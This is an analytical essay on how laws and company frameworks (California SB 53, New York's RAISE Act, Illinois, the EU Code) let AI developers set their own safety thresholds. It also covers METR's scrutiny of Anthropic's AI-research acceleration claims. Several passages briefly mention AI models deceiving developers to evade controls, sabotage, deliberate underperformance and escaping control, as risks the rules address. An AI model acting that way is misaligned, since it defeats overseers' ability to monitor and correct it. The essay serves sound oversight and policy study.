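Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Jin and Leslie relied on hospital admissions to rule out leniency as the whole explanation. Their result was Fung and colleagues' main evidence that restaurant grades were a success. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) looked for policy debates about adopting such grades and found the result cited in 61% of those they could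 identify.

Ho and colleagues wanted to build on the result for a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. When they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they found that southern California had had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history shortly before the grade cards were introduced. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

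| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards start in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which the outbreak had spared. Ho and colleagues repeated that analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced the cards in 1998. They found a drop in hospital admissions of about a quarter, much the same as for Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy on grades.

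In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state. But they acknowledged that the decline is not significant relative to the rest of southern California, the comparison that accounts for the outbreak. This does not prove that the cards had no effect on health, because hospital admissions for foodborne illness are rare and come in clusters. Los Angeles averaged only 213 salmonella admissions a year in the late 1990s, and Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that better study designs could have missed even a substantial effect.

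Newer evidence from New York is more favorable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study by Firestone and Hedberg, which found that after the city introduced grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. This comparison has the same weakness as the original Los Angeles study, because anything else that affected the city differently from the rest of the state in those years would also count as an effect of the grades.

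Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and their study does not contradict them. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003. Without the hospital result, it is unclear how much of that rise came from cleaner kitchens and how much from generous inspectors. The grades also cover only what happens inside the restaurant, and the eggs that caused the outbreak were contaminated before they arrived.

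## What AI laws and company policies leave to the developer

Unlike Los Angeles restaurants, frontier AI developers mostly choose the criteria they are scored on, even where a law requires them to publish the results. California passed the first American law of this kind in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws so similar that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three as a de facto national standard.

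### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The act's duties depend on two numbers, one of which is the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for successful answers). A common rule of thumb for the original run is that operations equal 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens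 needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which exceeds it.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

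The legislature defined the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A large developer therefore cannot leave biological weapons out of its framework, but it decides which tests bear on that risk and what score should cause concern.

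### A promise the company writes and the state enforces

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. One is setting and assessing the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. Another is using third parties to assess risk. The act sets no minimum for this, so a framework that provides for very little outside testing would seem to comply.

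A large developer must also follow its framework, which is the act's main step toward governance. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked only embarrassment, but now the state can penalize it. The developer still writes the framework that the state enforces, though, and can change it without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer whose model is about to cross a threshold could lawfully raise the threshold first, as long as it explained the change in time and did not mislead anyone about it.

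Developers changed their rules at convenient moments before the act existed. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

When a large developer makes a new frontier model available to others, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can publish these in a system card. If it uses a model only internally, it doesn't have to publish them, but it sends a summary of the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to the office through a records request.

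The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere belief alone therefore doesn't excuse a careless claim. A court could also find it misleading for a developer to report only the best of five runs. A developer that openly describes an easy test would probably not violate the ban.

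Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The act creates no routine review of redactions.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

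Earlier drafts would have left the company fewer choices. The version that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed in July 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final act, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and can only recommend changes to the legislature. The committee's September 2025 analysis shows that lawmakers also dropped a duty to commission independent audits starting in 2030. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

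The act's definitions exclude some damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but an incident qualifies only if it involves death or bodily injury, actual catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI model breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, the incident may meet none of these conditions. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, called that a mistake.

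### Claude models below the compute line

Legislators set the limit of 10²⁶ operations, so this is one threshold that no developer controls. The figure had already appeared in a 2023 presidential order on AI. But by the end of the act's first year, it no longer separated the most capable models from the rest.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes data on how the company trains its models. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Readers wondered whether the figure left out reinforcement learning, now a large part of training. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that it includes the later stages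 of training, as a user of the forum LessWrong notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic said only "most" models, so its largest, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained one model above that threshold, but most of its duties apply to individual frontier models. It does not have to publish a transparency report or report incidents for a smaller model, although the act encourages developers to report such incidents. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also refers only to frontier models. For smaller models, the public again depends on voluntary disclosure, such as the system cards Anthropic publishes.

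The threshold will cover less over time if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The same trend would undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, the concern that prompted the LessWrong discussion.

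Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold. Because the heavier duties also depend on revenue, this would mainly cover more models from large companies, though some smaller developers would take on the basic duties. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether people outside the company can check if a definition applies. Outsiders mostly cannot check compute, because the records of a training run belong to the developer.

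### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version she signed in March 2026 as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The original bill would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, which would have let a court judge the danger of the model itself, whatever the developer's framework permitted. They also define large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

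The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining their own approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

New York also gives more power to a regulator. An office within its Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the department has broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If it uses that authority to specify how developers report their tests, New York could move closer to an outside metric without passing another law.

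Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had dropped the same duty. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028.

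An Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Suppose one developer promises to restrict any model that solves at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and another sets its threshold at 80. Each has a model that solves 60. If neither restricts its model, the first developer fails the audit and the second passes, even though their models are equally capable. The audit can therefore show that a developer broke its promise, but not that the promise was too weak. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors measured every plant against the same legal limits.

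### The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The count includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act but would not be a frontier model under SB 53.

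Companies can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties also apply to companies that did not sign.

The safety chapter restricts several of the five choices. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must test with state-of-the-art elicitation, guard against models that deliberately underperform, and match the effort a realistic attacker could make. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators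 and found none.

Signatories still set the thresholds. Each writes criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, generally as tiers of capability, and explains them to the Commission's AI Office. If a risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the company must reduce it before proceeding. The AI Office normally receives the full model report by the time the model goes on sale, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

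Europe thus relies less on public disclosure than California does and more on an informed regulator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to reject a threshold it considers too high, which California's emergency office cannot do.

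### How company frameworks define danger

The laws refer back to the frameworks, so their effect depends largely on how precisely companies write those frameworks. OpenAI's framework defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for biological and other weapons if it can significantly help a person with a basic technical education make and use one. Anthropic decides which tests and scores show that a model can "significantly help," just as OpenAI decides what counts as "many" in its cybersecurity threshold.

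OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This clause makes the threshold depend partly on other companies' behavior, even though the danger from OpenAI's own model stays the same.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified a capability at which they would pause development.

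These scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave, so a careful company with a vague framework would score worse than one that wrote excellent rules and ignored them. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, and a critic might reasonably doubt that anyone can put a number on the risk of losing control of an AI system. For SB 53, however, the wording is decisive, because the state can enforce only what the framework promises.

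### Anthropic gives up the automatic pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Until February 2026, the policy's central promise was that if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would not release it and would pause further training if necessary. Version 3.0 removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have to do.

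In place of the pause, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work and publishes risk reports every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the trust that elects part of the board must approve major advances in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He writes that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

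Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one careful company stopped alone, it could leave AI development to less careful ones, and the world might be less safe. Kaplan told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company had also found its thresholds harder to measure than it expected, because its tests could neither confirm a danger nor rule it out. It doubted that any single company could build some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced governments. These arguments support rules for all developers, which Anthropic recommended in the same document.

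The evidence from banking suggests that removing the automatic pause may also make Anthropic's risk reports more candid. German banks' estimates were most biased where a low figure saved them capital. A developer that must pause when its model reaches a threshold has a similar reason to find that the model has not reached it. Without that requirement, Anthropic has less to lose by reporting a high risk, but such a report also no longer obliges it to do anything.

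Mowshowitz also objects that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that leads the field but does less than they call for is, by its own account, not doing enough. He cites the analyst Peter Wildeford, who would take this as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

The change may have had little legal effect, because SB 53 lets a company write a separate document for the state, as Anthropic did with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argues that this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly decisions, including its support for SB 53, its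 delay of the Mythos model and the length of its safety reports. If Calvin is right about the framework, California cannot enforce the promises that get the most public attention. The ban on misleading statements about risk would still apply to both documents.

### Who makes each choice

| Law or policy | What to measure | How to test | Threshold | Which models, and when | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
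| California, SB 53 (in force) | State defines the harm; developer picks the metric | Developer | Developer | State: above 10²⁶ operations, by release | Developer writes a summary and redacts it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Developer, subject to any state rules | Developer, subject to any state rules | Close to California | Close to California |
| Illinois (framework and audits from January 2028) | As in California | Developer | Developer; auditor checks that it complies | Close to California | Developer, with a yearly audit |
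| EU Code, safety chapter (enforceable since August 2026) | Code names four risks; developer picks the metric | Developer, to minimum standards and usually with outside evaluators | Developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | EU: above 10²⁵ operations or by designation, normally by release | Full report to the AI Office; summary to the public where needed |
| OpenAI's framework | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
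| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Company | Company | Company; no automatic pause | Company; risk reports every three to six months | Company, with outside review of some reports |

In every row, the developer sets the threshold. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone else may question it. Anthropic also wrote its separate threshold for AI-accelerated research and decides when its models have met it.

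### A disputed breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated its cybersecurity capability "High". The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage, for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

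OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It told *Fortune* that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Calvin said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

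OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it after someone complained, and chose the proxy test used to decide whether it applied. OpenAI may well be right about what it intended. But while an agency could have clarified the rule in advance in an ordinary regulatory dispute, here a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable.

The accusation also shows a benefit of the act. Because OpenAI had published its framework and the model's rating, a small outside group could compare the two and object within days.

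In a separate matter, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its AI agents carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 consider these gaps deliberate. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues based their recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify", and the act follows that approach. A year after the act passed, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defended the design and proposed ways to carry it out.

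Singer and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to decide what later rules should require. Singer and colleagues write that the act should not be the last step, and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it collects enough information about serious incidents.

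The compute threshold supports part of this argument. Legislators set it in 2025, and by the end of 2026 most new models from a leading developer fell below it. A statute that listed particular tests and pass marks might have become outdated in the same way. Companies would then have worked to meet an obsolete standard, and the public might have taken a pass as a sign of safety. A regulator with little experience of AI could also have chosen a worse test than the developer's own researchers would have.

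Disclosure has also produced evidence that critics use. SaferAI could score the twelve frameworks only because companies had published them, and the Midas Project needed OpenAI's framework to allege a breach. Some of the people behind the argument about outdated rules have since joined companies that the act regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and contributed to the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie report's advisers, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. These job changes do not affect whether the argument is sound.

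### The critics' reply

Critics accept that developers know more about their models than officials do, but they don't think developers should therefore have the final say. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, adopted this position in November 2026, when his administration published recommendations from a review that four outside experts advised. The state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had objected with Freedman to AI companies assessing themselves.

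The recommendations address the worry about outdated rules. State-licensed independent organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The law would specify who decides and what the tests must protect against, while the tests could change as often as the technology does. California has already passed SB 813, which creates a framework for such organizations.

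SB 53 also provides weaker verification than its supporters promised. It gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's records routinely or to test its models. The state depends on what companies report, on lawsuits, and on employees who come forward. The act protects those employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

The legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but each developer picks its own metric and threshold. If one company reports how many hacking tasks its model solved and another reports that its model stayed below its "Critical" threshold, a legislator cannot tell which model is more dangerous or what a common limit should be. These reports will be most useful for learning what companies are willing to promise.

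Making promises enforceable may discourage developers from making strong ones. A developer that commits to pause at a precise score risks a penalty if it continues, while one that commits to "consider appropriate measures" risks almost nothing. Competition for customers or staff could encourage stronger promises, and the Midas Project dispute gives companies a reason to write more clearly. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so it doesn't prevent a company from promising less.

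The stronger parts of the two positions are compatible. Rapid change is a good reason to keep specific scores out of a statute and to use developers' knowledge when designing tests. It is a much weaker reason to let each developer decide when its own model is too dangerous, because an outside body could revise that decision just as often. Such a body might still struggle to do this well because, as Cotra objects, nobody yet has a settled measure for the risk of losing control. Newsom's recommendations have no legal force unless the California legislature adopts them, and its members can introduce new bills from December 7.

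## Two company-defined AI measures and what outsiders found

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Twelve days later OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits tied to a different measure, one it had long used internally. Outsiders saw more of the evidence behind these two measures than usual, so we can trace how the companies' choices affected the results.

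### When progress counts as doubled

If AI does much of the work of improving AI, dangerous capabilities may appear before anyone has tests or safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore includes a threshold for AI R&D acceleration, the use of AI to speed up AI development. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it doubles the pace at which its models improve, making "as much progress in one year" as it would otherwise make in two.

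Anthropic compares its pace of progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast of it is enough.

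Anthropic had already revised this definition once. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1, which took effect on April 2. If, for example, half of a developer's yearly progress comes from its researchers' work and half from more computing power, AI that doubles the researchers' output raises overall progress to only 1.5 times the old pace.

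### The AECI

Anthropic estimates its pace partly with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index to combine many benchmark scores into one number. On Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, the best models have improved each year, on average, by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Anthropic's version uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on the same scale, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves depends on the gap between the model's score and the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose the share is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × gap)). A model with a score of 140 would then solve half the tasks in a benchmark of difficulty 140, 73% at difficulty 130 and 27% at difficulty 150. An analyst with results from enough benchmarks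 can estimate the model's score, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

The method becomes less precise when models can solve nearly all the tasks in the benchmarks. On a benchmark of difficulty 130, a model scoring 160 would solve 95% of the tasks and a model scoring 170 would solve 98%, and a few badly written questions could hide that difference. Someone therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks. Anthropic does this for the AECI, using both internal and public benchmarks. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

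To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic plots its best models' scores against time and divides the slope of a recent period by the slope of an earlier one. If the index rose by 12 points a year in the earlier period and by 23 in the recent one, the acceleration ratio is about 1.9. The ratio depends heavily on where the earlier period ends. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6, it was either 1.86 or 4.28 depending on that choice, according to a forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*.

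### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, not on this index, to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Claude model. Anthropic used the survey because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities and reviews developers' risk claims, published its review of the argument in May. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was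 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result.

At first, five employees chose a higher answer than the others. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR prepared an updated review assuming Anthropic would correct this.

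METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the result in one direction. Anthropic also told participants that the survey would help rule the capability level in or out, and asked them about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such matters accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

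Anthropic's reasoning had a larger gap because the company treated evidence that AI could not fully replace its researchers as evidence that the risk was low. METR pointed out that AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the research direction, and that this alone could speed up progress dramatically.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but a reader of its report had no good way of knowing that. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this criticism under its agreement with METR, but it let METR publish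 it without redactions.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and a lower answer option, such as a chance below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, for example how efficiently its algorithms used computing power and how much it spent on different parts of its research.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering the period up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code going into its products and systems, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The report also showed that growth in capabilities was speeding up, as a LessWrong user notes in *AI hallucinating misleading information*. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers,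 an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR, which also read the private version of the report, calculated that the figures there implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was correct, but it would also have been correct for a factor of 1.2, so readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was to its threshold.

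METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward the company's verdict that it had not. METR's main complaint was thus about how the company presented its evidence.

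### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Over the following months Anthropic published further estimates, putting the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and at about 1.7 times in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card. Meanwhile, from August 12 to October 29, METR conducted a much deeper investigation at the company's invitation. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

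METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. They also did about 15 interviews and met frequently with two of the researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

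Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. An independent tester who controlled the whole metric but could test only released models would therefore have missed much of the acceleration visible in the unreleased ones. For this risk, controlling the metric is of limited use without access to the company's unpublished work.

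METR's interval also runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the estimate alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. From all the evidence, METR judged that models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. This share matters because the policy uses two baselines, the earlier pace of progress and the pace Anthropic would have achieved without AI. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times as fast as before, and the actual pace is about 1.6 times that.

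If Anthropic had defined its threshold by productivity, a possible reading of the wording it clarified in April, its employees' estimates would have put it far beyond a doubling. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as a company's pace.

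The AECI could also mislead in either direction. It may overstate the acceleration because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look fast. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, according to a German translation of METR's findings in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their result is unlikely to come from a wish to confirm an earlier forecast.

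METR did not identify any shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would clearly stop the acceleration in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic provided more information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible obstacles. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

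Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

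This is a serious argument, because the most useful evidence about why research is accelerating may also be the most useful to a competitor. But readers cannot test it, since they do not know what Anthropic removed. After OpenAI published data on its own training in late November, Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that such data could not be very commercially sensitive, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic published comparable data on December 4. Neither publication proves that the redactions went too far, because METR had seen much more than this one kind of data. Clearly, though, how much the public can see depends partly on what a company thinks is in its interest at the time.

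METR, an outside body, compared the hidden evidence with Anthropic's public account and found that account too reassuring. Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's own reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can also dispute redactions in public under a separate agreement that Anthropic announced in October.

### A threshold met by expectation

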